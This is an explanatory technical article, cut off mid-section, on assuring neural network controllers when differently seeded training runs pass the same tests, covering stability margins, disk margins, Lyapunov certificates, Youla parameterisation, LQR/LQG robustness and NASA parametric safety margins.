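# Assuring neural network controllers when many trained versions perform acceptably

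## Feedback control, stability margins and controllers that differ but pass the same tests

A neural controller computes its output with a trained neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds or even millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure starts from random weights and changes them step by step until the controller performs well. Running the same procedure from another random start produces different weights, and the second controller may pass every performance test that the first one passed. People who decide whether such a controller may go into an aircraft or a robot therefore need to know whether their evidence applies to only the tested weights, to every set of weights that scores as well, or to the training procedure itself.

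### Feedback and stability

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. A controller measures the plant's state, compares it with a target and acts on the plant to reduce the difference. This action changes the next measurement. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) defines feedback as a connection of two systems in which each influences the other. The plant and controller connected in this way form the closed loop.

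In a car's cruise control, for example, the car is the plant, and the controller moves the throttle according to the gap between the measured speed and the set speed. When the car starts up a hill, it slows down, the controller opens the throttle, and the gap gradually closes. At the top, the car briefly runs slightly too fast. The closed loop is stable if bounded disturbances, such as hills and gusts of wind, cause only bounded errors in speed.

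Feedback can also create instability. If the controller reacts too strongly or too late, its correction arrives after the error has changed sign, and each correction makes the next error larger. Åström and Murray show the trade-off on a plant with three equal lags in a row and a controller that multiplies the error by a fixed gain. With gains of 1, 2 and 5, the remaining error after a change of target is 50%, 33% and 17%, but the response oscillates more and more. By a short calculation, the loop reaches the edge of instability at a gain of 8. An engineer who judged the controller only by the remaining error would keep raising the gain towards that limit.

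### How training produces the weights, and what the seed does

Engineers train neural controllers in two main ways. In imitation, they record which action an expert (a person or an existing controller) takes in many situations and adjust the weights until the network reproduces those actions. In training by reward, the network controls a simulated plant, and engineers adjust the weights to raise its score. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) used reward to train controllers for a cart that carries a flexible rod. At each time step, the controller earns up to one point for keeping the cart and rod near rest and up to one point for using little force. A two-second run has 2,000 steps, so the highest possible score is 4,000.

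Both methods use random numbers to set the starting weights and usually to order the training examples. The seed is the number that starts the random generator, so it fixes all of these choices. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) point out in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that each controller trained by reward also accumulates its own experience, so two runs learn from different data.

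A very small change can make two training runs diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a network partway, copied it, slightly changed the copy and then trained both with the same data order and noise. Changing a single weight early in training reliably sent the copies to different end points, but doing so later did not. To judge whether two end points really differed, they measured how far the error rose along a straight line between the two sets of weights. Wider, shallower networks and a gentler start to training reduced this early sensitivity but did not remove it. The experiment explains why weights differ between seeds, but it used image and language networks, so it does not show how differently two controllers would move a plant.

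### Three ways in which acceptable controllers differ

Some controllers differ only in their lists of weights. Each neuron in a network adds up weighted inputs and passes the sum through a fixed curve. If an engineer swaps two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. One of the networks that Junnarkar and colleagues trained for comparison has two layers of 19 neurons, so the same controller can be written in about 1.5 × 10³⁴ orderings. The common ReLU curve leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In networks that use it, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights also keeps the output the same.

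This kind of difference has almost no effect on safety. The closed loop moves in the same way from every state, so test results and proofs about one version's behaviour also hold for the other. The exceptions involve errors in the weights themselves, because rounding the stored numbers can degrade a badly scaled version more than a well scaled one. The distance between two lists of weights is also a poor measure of how differently two controllers behave, so Kwok and colleagues repeated their comparisons after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other.

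Controllers that pass the same tests can differ more dangerously in states the tests never reached. Two simple controllers without neural networks show this. Take a cart of unit mass with position x and velocity v, both measured from the target, and let every test start with v = −x, so the cart is already moving towards the target. Controller A applies the force −x − 2v, and controller B applies 0.5x − 0.5v. Along the tested motion both forces equal x, so the cart comes to rest in the same way. Controller A is stable from any start, but with controller B even a tiny deviation from the tested line grows in proportion to e^(0.5t), doubling about every 1.4 seconds. Sensor noise would quickly reveal this instability in a real laboratory, but a noise-free simulation could run for a long time without revealing it.

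Gross and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Their plant is a simulated taxi that has to pick up and deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. They trained 100 networks by imitation on one dataset, changing only the random seed, and analyzed them with a model checker, a program that works through every state a system can reach and the probability of reaching it. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and were certain to finish five jobs. The other 18 did not reliably finish the task. The researchers then tested five networks that were indistinguishable over five jobs on longer shifts. At seven jobs, their probabilities of finishing were 0, 1, 0, 0.176 and 0.94. At eight jobs, only one had any chance of finishing (0.23), and at nine none did. A majority vote among the five always finished seven jobs but never eight.

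The taxi moves on a grid with almost no physics, so the numbers do not transfer to aircraft. But the check that found the networks identical was far stricter than any ordinary test, because it covered every state reachable in the five-job task. Repeating that check cannot reveal differences that appear only in other states. An engineer has to test those states, prove something about the controller's behavior there, or keep the plant away from them.

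Other acceptable controllers behave differently during the tests and still get the same score. On the cart with the rod, one controller could use more force and settle sooner than another but earn the same total number of points. Gross and colleagues note that different strategies for one objective can be equally optimal while visiting different states. The difference is in the test recordings but is lost when everything is added into one score. An engineer who also measures peak force, or the margins defined below, can see it and choose between the controllers.

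The strongest evidence that equal scores can hide important differences comes from outside control. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied image recognition, medical imaging, language and health-record systems. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that score equally well on data like the training data. Changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed left those scores the same but changed the results of stress tests, which probe behaviour under conditions chosen for their practical importance. They distinguish this from a mismatch between training data and real use, which should give identically trained predictors the same defects. The distinction also helps to diagnose controllers. If the controllers from every seed fail in crosswinds, the engineer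 should look at the training simulation, but if only one in five fails, the training task does not determine how a controller behaves in crosswinds.

### The acceptable set

Machine learning researchers have a definition for "all models that are good enough". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives it as every model f in a class with

Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε,

where f* is the best model and ε is a tolerance. For a controller with a score J to maximise, the acceptable set contains every parameter set (every complete list of weights) whose score is at least J* − ε, with J* the best score. The literature calls it the Rashomon set, after an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman. Gross and colleagues use that name more narrowly, for controllers with identical behaviour and different internals.

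The tolerance should be small enough that the lost performance doesn't matter in practice. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives the example of staying within 1% of the best accuracy. If the best rod-and-cart controller scored 3,000 points, a 1% tolerance would admit any controller that scored at least 2,970. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) includes an alternative definition that uses a fixed limit, which suits an engineer who has a written requirement such as a maximum tracking error.

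Nobody can list the whole set of acceptable controllers. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) calls finding all members of such a set computationally infeasible and uses a finite sample of models instead. For controllers, the sample would usually come from repeated training, so it can miss controllers that meet the score threshold but that training seldom produces, including bad ones. The measured score is also an estimate from a limited number of runs, so a controller near the threshold may be wrongly accepted or rejected.

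### Gain, phase and delay margins

A model of a plant is never exact, so engineers want to know how wrong it can be before the closed loop becomes unstable. The loop transfer function L(jω) gives the factor by which a sine wave of frequency ω grows or shrinks, and the angle by which it shifts, in one trip around the loop. Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, insert a factor f into the loop, equal to 1 when the model is exact. A loop that starts out stable reaches the edge of instability when 1 + fL(jω) = 0 at some frequency, because a wave at that frequency can then sustain itself.

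- The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can change before the loop becomes unstable, with f a positive number. Engineers often state it in decibels, 20 log₁₀ f, so that a factor of 2 is about 6 dB. There can be a lower limit as well as an upper one.
- The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that brings the loop to the same edge when the amplification stays as it is. The course notes *Stability margins* compute it in two steps: find the frequency at which L has magnitude one, then add 180° to the phase of L there.
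- The delay margin is the longest added time delay that the loop tolerates. As Liquid Instruments' *Assessing stability in feedback control loops* explains, a delay of τ seconds leaves the size of a wave alone and adds a lag of ωτ radians. Dividing the phase margin in radians by the frequency at which it occurs therefore gives the delay margin. If L has magnitude one at several frequencies, the smallest result counts.

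Seiler and colleagues work through the loop L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). The closed loop stays stable if the amplification rises by a factor of less than 3.6 (11 dB) or falls to any positive value. The phase margin is 29.1° (0.508 radians) at 1.78 radians per second, which gives a delay margin of about 0.29 seconds.

These figures describe one change at a time, whereas real plants differ from their models in amplification and phase together. In the same example, an amplification 23% too high combined with a lag of 23° destabilises the loop, although neither change comes near its own limit. Seiler and colleagues also construct a loop with a phase margin of 45° and permitted gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1 that a small joint change makes unstable. They add that classical hand-designed controllers seldom had enough adjustable parts to produce such a loop. Automated optimisation over a rich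 class of controllers can produce one, by improving both separate margins while making the loop weaker against joint changes. Neural controllers are as rich a class as engineers have, so the warning applies fully to them.

Plants with several inputs have the same problem across channels. In a simplified spinning satellite, each input on its own tolerates any increase in gain and up to 90° of lag, but multiplying one input by 0.9 and the other by 1.1 at the same time makes the satellite unstable.

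### The disk margin

The disk margin covers joint changes directly. In the balanced case (skew zero), where gain may rise or fall by the same factor, it allows every

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ),

where δ is any complex number of size less than a. The disk margin is the largest a for which the loop stays stable for all these f. Seiler and colleagues prove that for a stable loop it equals one divided by the largest value, over all frequencies, of |S(jω) − ½|, with S = 1/(1 + L).

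The classical margins follow from it. Setting δ to the real numbers −a and a shows that a disk margin of size a guarantees stability for gain factors between

(2 − a)/(2 + a) and (2 + a)/(2 − a).

A purely imaginary δ changes only the phase, and the largest one gives a guaranteed phase margin of

2 arctan(a/2).

Junnarkar and colleagues required a = 0.353 for their rod-and-cart controller. The loop must therefore tolerate gain changes by any factor from 0.70 to 2.353/1.647 = 1.43 (±3.1 dB), phase changes of up to 2 arctan(0.1765) = 20.0°, and every combination of gain and phase inside the disk. The table lists this requirement alongside loops from Seiler and colleagues, including an aircraft's vertical-acceleration control.

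| Loop | a | Guaranteed gain factors | Guaranteed phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning satellite, both inputs varying | 0.0997 | 0.905 to 1.105 | 5.7° |
| Rod on a cart, required value | 0.353 | 0.70 to 1.43 | 20.0° |
| Worked example, L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10) | 0.46 | 0.63 to 1.59 | 25.8° |
| Aircraft control, plant input | 0.774 | 0.442 to 2.263 | 42.3° |

The guaranteed margins can be lower than gain and phase margins measured separately. In the worked example, the loop tolerates a gain factor of 3.6 when only the gain changes, but the guaranteed factor is 1.59 because the disk margin also covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Even a good margin protects only against model errors that stay within it. Seiler and colleagues show measurements from many hard disk drives that agree with the design model at low frequencies but scatter widely at high ones, where a rule of thumb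 such as 45° of phase margin would not be enough.

All these formulas assume a linear loop, but a neural network is not linear. Engineers can replace the network with its linear approximation near one operating point, which gives a margin for small motions around that point. Junnarkar and colleagues instead let δ stand for any unknown system, possibly nonlinear, whose amplification stays below a, and prove that the loop is stable for every such system.

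### Lyapunov functions and certificates

A Lyapunov function V assigns each state of the closed loop an energy-like number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system moves. Finding such a function proves, without simulating any trajectories, that the state cannot drift away from the target and, under mild conditions, must settle there.

For the cart with controller A, V = 1.5x² + xv + 0.5v² is a Lyapunov function. For every state except x = v = 0, V is positive and its derivative along the motion, −x² − v², is negative. The argument covers all starting positions and velocities, including untested ones. Controller B has no Lyapunov function because it is unstable.

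V is an example of a certificate, a mathematical object that proves a stated property and can be checked without trusting whoever found it. Finding a certificate can be hard, but checking the one above takes a few lines of algebra. In the method of Junnarkar and colleagues, the certificate is a table of numbers (a matrix) that defines a V of this form, together with auxiliary numbers that bound the network's curves and the model error. A computer checks a single inequality between matrices, and if it holds, the controller has the required disk margin. Failing to find a certificate doesn't prove that the controller is unstable, because the chosen form of V may be too simple to show that it is stable. A certificate also depends on the accuracy of its model, so the proof may not apply to a real cart with friction or backlash that the equations leave out.

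### One parameter set, a family, or the training process

The certificate for controller A is evidence only about a controller with gains 1 and 2. Similarly, a measured phase margin is evidence only about the parameter set that was tested. If the engineer retrains or edits the controller, someone has to repeat the certification and the measurement.

The same V can certify a family of controllers. For a controller that applies the force −k₁x − k₂v, V keeps decreasing whenever k₁ > 0, k₂ > 1 and 4k₁(k₂ − 1) > (3 − k₁ − k₂)². Every pair of gains in that region is stable, so an engineer can change the gains within it without a new proof. Junnarkar and colleagues use this idea during training. They hold the certificate fixed and move the trained weights to the nearest weights that satisfy its inequality. The certified family can differ from the acceptable set, because it may contain stable controllers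 that perform poorly and leave out good ones that this V cannot certify.

Evidence about a training process concerns what the next run is likely to produce. The taxi experiment gives this kind of evidence, since 82 of 100 seeds produced a controller that finished five jobs with certainty. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes the same distinction in medical imaging, between comparing two single models and comparing two distributions of models over seeds, and uses simulation to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one method better. A success rate does not identify the good controllers, and it is only as informative as the test behind it, since the five networks that failed on longer shifts all counted as successes at five jobs. A manufacturer that ships one frozen controller can concentrate on that controller's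 weights, but one that retrains for every update needs evidence about the family or the process, or has to examine each new controller from the beginning.

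## What classical control theory proves about sets of acceptable controllers

Control engineers have worked with families of acceptable controllers for decades, because hardly any plant has only one stabilising controller. For linear plants, whose response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each, engineers can often write down the whole set of stabilising controllers, then use margins and performance requirements to choose from it.

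### All stabilising gains for a cart

The cart of unit mass has the transfer function 1/s². Each division by s stands for one integration over time, first from force to velocity and then from velocity to position. A controller kp + kd s applies kp newtons for every metre of error and kd newtons for every metre per second at which the error changes. The roots of

s² + kd s + kp = 0

determine how the closed loop moves. Both have negative real parts, so that every motion dies out, exactly when kp and kd are positive. Every pair of positive gains therefore stabilises the cart. The Lyapunov function in the previous section certified only part of this set. It covers the pair (kp, kd) = (1, 1.4) but neither (1, 0.2) nor (100, 20), although all three pairs are stable.

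The loop transfer function is L(s) = (kp + kd s)/s². It has magnitude one at the frequency ω for which

ω² = (kd² + √(kd⁴ + 4kp²))/2,

and the phase margin there is arctan(kd ω/kp). For this loop the disk margin works out as 2kd/√(kd² + 4kp).

| (kp, kd) | ω (radians per second) | Phase margin | Disk margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.4) | 1.54 | 65.2° | 1.15 | 0.74 s |
| (1, 0.2) | 1.01 | 11.4° | 0.20 | 0.20 s |
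| (100, 20) | 20.6 | 76.3° | 1.41 | 0.065 s |

The gain margin does not distinguish these controllers, since multiplying both gains by any positive number leaves them positive. The controller (100, 20) has the best phase margin and disk margin but tolerates the shortest delay. Even (1, 0.2), with a phase margin of 11°, tolerates a delay three times as long.

The difference comes from speed. Multiplying kp by 100 and kd by 10 makes the cart go through the same motion ten times as fast. The phase and disk margins do not change, but a given delay takes up ten times as much of the motion. Controller A from the previous section, with kp = 1 and kd = 2, has the same phase margin as the controller with kp = 100 and kd = 20, but its delay margin is 0.65 seconds.

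A performance test would not show the engineer which controllers become unstable when there is a delay. Suppose the test requires a cart released at rest one metre from the target to be within 5 cm of it after six seconds. The gains (1, 1.4) and (100, 20) both pass, while (1, 0.2) leaves the cart about half a metre away. If the computer and motor add a delay of 0.1 seconds, (100, 20) becomes unstable but (1, 1.4) remains stable. An engineer with fast electronics and a strong motor might still prefer (100, 20), which brings the cart within 5 cm in about half a second, but would also need a model that is accurate at around 20 radians per second.

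### Every linear controller for a stable plant

The cart's controller had a fixed form with two gains. Engineers can also describe every linear controller, however complicated, that stabilises a given linear plant. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, credit concurrent work by Youla and Kučera in the 1970s with the first such description. For a stable plant P it is

K = Q/(1 − PQ),

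where Q, the Youla parameter, is any stable linear system.

The formula describes a controller that contains a model of the plant. The controller sends its output to both the plant and the model, then subtracts the model's response from the plant's measured response. Q receives only this difference and the target. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, the difference is zero, so no signal travels around the loop and none can build up.

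Any K of this form stabilises P, because the closed loop's responses to targets and disturbances are Q, PQ, 1 − PQ and P(1 − PQ), which are all sums and products of stable systems. Conversely, if a linear controller K stabilises P, then Q = K/(1 + PK) must be stable, because it is the closed loop's response from the target to the plant's input. Solving for K gives the formula back, so the formula covers every stabilising linear controller.

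For example, the plant P = 1/(s + 1) settles by itself with a time constant of one second. Q = 0.5 gives K = 0.5(s + 1)/(s + 0.5), and Q = 5 gives K = 5(s + 1)/(s − 4). Both closed loops are stable, but the controller for Q = 5 is itself unstable, so without the plant's feedback its output would grow as e^(4t).

The two also differ in how much model error they tolerate. Suppose the real plant is P + Δ, where Δ is an unknown stable error. The model copy no longer cancels the plant's response completely, so a signal can leave Q, pass through Δ and come back to Q. The gain of a stable system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal's overall size. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if the gains of Q and Δ multiply to less than one, because the signal then shrinks on every trip. Q = 0.5 therefore tolerates every error with a gain below 2, but for Q = 5 the guarantee covers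 only errors with a gain below 0.2.

Those limits are exact. If the error is Δ = −δ/(0.01s + 1), the closed loop has a root at s = 100(Qδ − 1), which is positive when δ exceeds 1/Q. With δ = 0.3, the response of the loop with Q = 5 grows as e^(50t), while the loop with Q = 0.5 stays stable.

Two more choices of Q show why an engineer would ever accept a lower tolerance.

| Q | Final output for a target of 1 | Time constant of the response | Tolerated gain of the plant error |
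|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 s | below 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 s | below 1 |
| (s + 1)/(0.1s + 1) | 1 | 0.1 s | below 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 s | below 0.2 |

Q = 5 belongs to the stabilising set, but it is a poor controller because the output settles at five times the target. The choice between Q = 1 and Q = (s + 1)/(0.1s + 1) is harder. Both reach the target, but the second is ten times as fast and tolerates a tenth as much model error. The loss of tolerance is smaller than the table suggests if the model is accurate at low frequencies. For a linear error, the limit at each frequency is 1/|Q(jω)|, which for the fast controller is close to 1 at low frequencies and falls towards 0.1 only at high ones.

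The cart is not stable on its own, so the simple formula does not apply to it. Barbara and colleagues describe the general structure, which starts from one stabilising controller and an observer. The observer is a program that predicts the next measurement, and Q acts on the prediction errors. Because Q can be any stable system, they use a trainable neural network as Q.

### What optimality guarantees when every state is measured

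Engineers can also choose a controller by optimisation. The linear-quadratic regulator minimises

∫ (xᵀWx + uᵀRu) dt

for a linear plant, where x is the state, u is the control, and the matrices W and R set the price of deviations and of control effort. The optimal control is a fixed matrix times the measured state. For the cart with cost ∫(x² + u²)dt, the optimal gains are kp = 1 and kd = √2, almost exactly the pair (1, 1.4).

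Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, derive the regulator's margins from an inequality that Kalman had proved for plants with one input:

|1 + L(jω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency.

The curve of L(jω) in the complex plane stays outside a circle of radius 1 around the point −1. Multiplying L by a factor f brings the loop to the edge of instability only if the curve passes through −1/f. For every f above ½, that point lies between −2 and 0, inside the circle, so the curve does not pass through it. Where L has magnitude one, staying outside the circle means that the angle between L and −1 is at least 60°. The regulator therefore tolerates any gain factor above ½ or any phase change of less than 60°.

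The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The plant is linear, and the controller acts continuously. A controller that acts at fixed time steps has smaller margins, which approach these values as the steps get shorter.
- The controller measures every state exactly.
- The cost contains no product of state and control, a condition that Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, attach to the same margins.
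- With several inputs, R is diagonal. All channels may then change in gain together, or all in phase.
- R is positive definite, and either W is too or the plant has no undamped modes. The controls must also be able to stabilise the plant, and the cost must reflect every mode that would not die out by itself.

Lehtomaki and colleagues show that the condition on R matters by constructing a two-input regulator, with a non-diagonal R, that an arbitrarily small change at the plant's input can destabilise. The guaranteed margins still exist, but at a point inside the controller's calculation, where no physical error occurs.

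The lower limit of ½ matters in practice because an actuator that reaches its limit, or saturates, acts like a reduced gain. Lehtomaki and colleagues trace much of their work to a study of the Trident submarine's depth-keeping controller, in which the closed loop became unstable when one of two actuators saturated. For plants that are stable on their own, they give a different design equation that allows the gain to fall to zero and the phase to change by up to 90°.

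The guarantee does not ensure that a controller tolerates any particular delay. For the cart, Kalman's inequality reduces to kd² ≥ 2kp, which the gains kp = 100 and kd = 20 satisfy. The controller with these gains is optimal for the cost ∫(10,000x² + 200v² + u²)dt, but it fails once the added delay reaches 65 milliseconds. The controller with kp = 10,000 and kd = 200 is also optimal for some cost, but it tolerates only 6.5 milliseconds.

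The guarantee also belongs only to the exact optimum, and not to every controller that scores nearly as well. For a cart released at rest one metre from the target, the cost ∫(x² + u²)dt comes to

(1 + kp²)/(2kd) + kd/(2kp).

The optimal gains give a quadratic cost of 1.414 and a phase margin of 65.5°. Gains of 1 and 1 give a cost of 1.5, which is 6% higher, and a phase margin of 52°. A tolerance of 10% would put them in the acceptable set, although they violate Kalman's inequality. Training by reward comes close to the optimum at best, so engineers cannot assume that a neural controller has the margins the inequality guarantees just because they trained it on a quadratic cost.

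### Doyle's counterexample

Most real controllers cannot measure every state. They usually estimate the state with a Kalman filter, which runs a model of the plant and continually corrects the estimate using the available measurements. The regulator then uses the estimated state as if it were the true one. This combination is called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian controller, and it is again optimal if the model is exact and the noise has the assumed form.

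Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, asked which margins survive. His abstract reads "There are none." His counterexample has two states, of which the controller measures only x₁, with noise v:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w.

The cost is ∫(q(x₁ + x₂)² + u²)dt, and the disturbance w has intensity σ relative to the measurement noise. The optimal regulator multiplies the sum of the estimated states by f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects both estimates by d = 2 + √(4 + σ) times the prediction error. If the real plant responds m times as strongly to the control as the model does, the closed loop's characteristic polynomial has the constant term

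1 + (1 − m)df,

and the loop is unstable when this term is negative. The factor m must therefore stay below 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10, so a control effect just over 1% stronger than expected destabilises the loop. If both states were measured, the same regulator would be stable for every m above 0.2. Since f and d are always greater than 4, a 6.25% increase destabilises the loop in this example for any positive q and σ. As q and σ grow, the tolerated increase in gain shrinks towards zero, and Doyle found that the tolerated decrease does too.

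The filter causes the trouble because it predicts the plant's response from the nominal gain. When the real gain differs, the filter estimates the state incorrectly, and the regulator acts on that estimate. Lehtomaki and colleagues prove that the regulator's full margins return if the filter is given the correct model of the changed plant, but a controller in service would seldom have that model.

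Doyle's plant is unstable on its own, but he notes that stable plants with the same defect are easy to construct. He does not claim that every such controller is fragile in this way, and he suggests that adding fictitious noise to the filter's design may restore some margin. He concludes that designers have to check the margins of each design, as classical engineers already did. Engineers who train a neural controller on incomplete measurements have to do the same, because the controller also has to infer what it cannot measure.

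### Rating a controller by the plants it can handle

Gain and phase margins describe changes in a signal, but engineers often know their uncertainty in physical terms, such as a range of payload weights. There is no agreed alternative, and *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) describes a continuing lack of standard metrics for verifying and validating controllers. *Figures of Merit for Control Verification*, by Crespo, Kenny and Giesy of a NASA research group, offers one candidate, which rates a controller by the largest set of plants for which it still meets its specifications.

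The engineer lists the plant's uncertain parameters and their nominal values, and chooses a shape, such as a ball or a box, for a set of possible values around the nominal ones. An optimisation program then enlarges the set until it reaches a plant for which the controller fails some specification. The size of the set at that point is the parametric safety margin. If the controller already fails on the nominal plant, the margin is negative and measures how far the plant would have to change before the controller met the specification.

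Suppose the cart's mass m is uncertain, with a nominal value of 1 kg, and a cart released from rest must overshoot the target by no more than about 16% of the starting distance, which requires m ≤ kd²/kp. Gains of (1, 1.4) meet the requirement up to 1.96 kg, so their margin above the nominal mass is 0.96 kg. The margin for (100, 20) is 3 kg. Gains of (1, 0.2) meet the requirement only up to 0.04 kg, so their margin is −0.96 kg. The gains (100, 20) have the largest margin, but only because this analysis does not include delay among the uncertain parameters.

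Crespo and colleagues applied the metric to eleven controllers that other engineers had designed for a 1990 benchmark problem in which a spring joins two masses. They treated six parameters as uncertain: both masses, the spring's stiffness, a nonlinear term in the spring, the actuator lag and the loop gain. Each controller had to keep the loop stable, bring the response to a sudden push within ±0.1 after 15 seconds, and keep its command within ±1. The table lists five of the eleven controllers with their safety margins for each requirement.

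| Controller | Gain margin | Phase margin | Stability | Settling | Command limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15.1 dB | 57.2° | 0.562 | 0.212 | −∞ |
| W2 | 6.0 dB | 34.2° | 0.754 | −0.024 | 0.639 |
| W1 | 3.3 dB | 24.5° | 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.517 |
| B2 | 2.8 dB | 27.2° | 0.437 | 0.038 | 0.141 |
| B1 | 1.8 dB | 18.9° | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

Controller D has by far the largest classical margins, but W2 stays stable over a larger set of plants. The search found no plant on which D stays within the command limit. Only W1, B1 and B2 meet all three requirements on the nominal plant. B2 has the best overall rating of the eleven controllers, 0.038, although its gain margin in decibels is less than a fifth of D's. Crespo and colleagues conclude that nominal gain and phase margins do not reliably indicate robust stability, because these margins do not depend on how the physical parameters enter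 the plant.

Even the best-rated controller, B2, violated at least one requirement on an estimated 87% of plants when the researchers assigned probabilities to the parameters, compared with 91% for W1 and 98% for B1. The ratings also depend on judgement, because the researchers assumed four times as much uncertainty in the masses as in the actuator lag, and they call those proportions subjective.

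The companion paper *A Verification-driven Approach to Control Analysis and Tuning*, by Crespo, Kenny and Giesy, uses a probabilistic version of the metric to improve W2. The retuned controller, Z, has slightly smaller classical margins than W2 (5 dB and 31.6°), but it meets all three requirements on the nominal plant. Its overall index is 0.356, more than five times B2's 0.066. This is still a weak guarantee, because by the researchers' formula a six-dimensional ball of radius 0.356 contains less than 0.01% of the assumed probability. Z may well work on many plants outside the ball, but the index does not prove that it does.

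The companion paper also reverses the method to find sets of acceptable controllers. The engineer fixes the range of plants and enlarges a box of gains until some controller in the box fails on some plant in the range. For the cart, with masses from 0.8 to 1.2 kg, the same limit on overshoot, and starting gains of kp = 1 and kd = 1.4, the box can grow by 0.2 in each direction. At the corner where both gains are 1.2, a cart with a mass of 1.2 kg just meets the limit. Every combination of kp from 0.8 to 1.2 and kd from 1.2 to 1.6 is therefore acceptable for every mass in the range. A large box also rules out a fragile controller, one that fails after a small change in its gains.

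Such a box would be hard to apply to retrained networks, because their weights may lie far outside it. The search would also have to cover thousands of weights instead of two gains.

### Which results need a linear plant

The rule that any positive gains stabilise the cart, the margins computed from L(jω) and the formula K = Q/(1 − PQ) all use transfer functions, so they require a linear plant and a linear controller. Researchers have extended the Youla structure to nonlinear plants, but they then have to specify which definition of stability they are using. Barbara and colleagues note that the various definitions essentially coincide for linear systems. They show that when a nonlinear plant has incomplete measurements and is subject to unknown disturbances, a stable Q no longer guarantees the strong kind of stability in which motions from different starting points converge.

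The small-gain theorem also applies to nonlinear systems, as long as each system in the loop has a finite gain, which a neural network can have. If a network's output is never more than five times as large as its input, the network can replace Q = 5 in the earlier example, and the loop stays stable for every plant error with a gain below 0.2. Because the theorem uses only the sizes of signals, it may not establish the stability of a combination that is stable.

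Part of the linear-quadratic guarantee also extends to nonlinear plants. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, showed that linear-quadratic regulators tolerate many nonlinear and time-varying changes to a linear plant. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators*, then proved the same limits, a gain factor above ½ and a phase change below 60°, for optimal controllers of nonlinear plants. Their proof assumes that the control enters the plant's equations linearly, that the penalty on the control is quadratic with no products between channels, and that the controller measures every state.

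Tsitsiklis and Athans found that replacing the quadratic penalty with a steeper penalty on large controls reduces the tolerance for lost gain. For a penalty of u²ⁿ, their condition gives a lower limit on the gain of 1 − 1/(2n), so penalising the fourth power of the force instead of the square raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.75. Engineers who reshape a reward to discourage large forces may therefore weaken the guarantee that even a perfectly trained controller would have.

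Because linear plants are a special case of nonlinear ones, Doyle's linear counterexample also rules out a general margin guarantee for optimal nonlinear controllers that rely on estimated states.

The NASA metrics need only a simulation and a list of specifications, so they work with nonlinear plants and any kind of controller. For example, *An Adaptive Control Technology for Safety of a GTM-like Aircraft* (Matsutani, Gibson and colleagues) used a stand-alone verification method to compare a fixed controller for a transport aircraft with a version that adapts in flight. An engineer could rate a neural controller in the same way. But the optimisation can miss the nearest failing plant and stop at a farther one, which makes the reported margin too large. Crespo and colleagues recommend testing sample plants inside the reported set to catch such errors, and they say that absolute guarantees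 are not possible. In their benchmark, the stability requirement covered only small motions around the resting point.

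## Stability margins of one trained network, proved and measured

Margins computed from the loop transfer function assume a linear loop, but a neural controller's gain can vary with how far the plant moves and around which point.

### How the margin changes with the motion

A controller with a single neuron is enough to show the effect. Take an unstable plant with one state x,

dx/dt = x + u,

and the controller u = −2x − 2 tanh(x). The tanh curve has a slope of one at zero and levels off at ±1. For small x the controller therefore acts like u = −4x, but for large x each further unit of x adds only about two units of control.

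A linear controller u = −Kx has a disk margin of 2(K − 1)/(K + 1) on this plant. For small motions around zero, K = 4, so the loop has a disk margin of 1.2 and tolerates any loss of actuator strength down to a factor of 0.25. Far from zero, K is close to 2, so the disk margin falls to about 0.67 and the lowest tolerated factor rises to about 0.5. An engineer who linearised the network only at zero would miss these smaller margins.

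| Actuator strength | Starting distances from which x returns to zero |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | all |
| 0.45 | below 9.0 |
| 0.4 | below 4.0 |
| 0.3 | below 1.3 |
| 0.25 | none |

The operating point affects the disk margin in the same way. If a steady push of about 5 holds the plant at x = 3, the neuron's response is almost flat there, and the disk margin is only 0.68 even for tiny motions around that point.

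### From a network to a matrix inequality

Junnarkar and colleagues prove a single disk margin without linearising the network. The margin holds for motions of every size, as long as the rest of the plant model is linear.

Junnarkar and colleagues first collect the network's activation functions, the fixed curves that its neurons apply, in one block. These are the only nonlinear parts of a typical network, so what remains is a linear system. It takes the plant's measurement and the activation functions' outputs, and computes the control and the activation functions' next inputs. An ordinary layered network fits this form once its layers are stacked in one list, and the controller can also have states of its own that serve as memory. In the rod-and-cart experiment, the controller has two memory states and 16 activation functions, so its weights fill a 19-by-19 table. The networks have no biases,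 the constants that neurons usually add to their sums, because a bias could shift the point at which the loop comes to rest.

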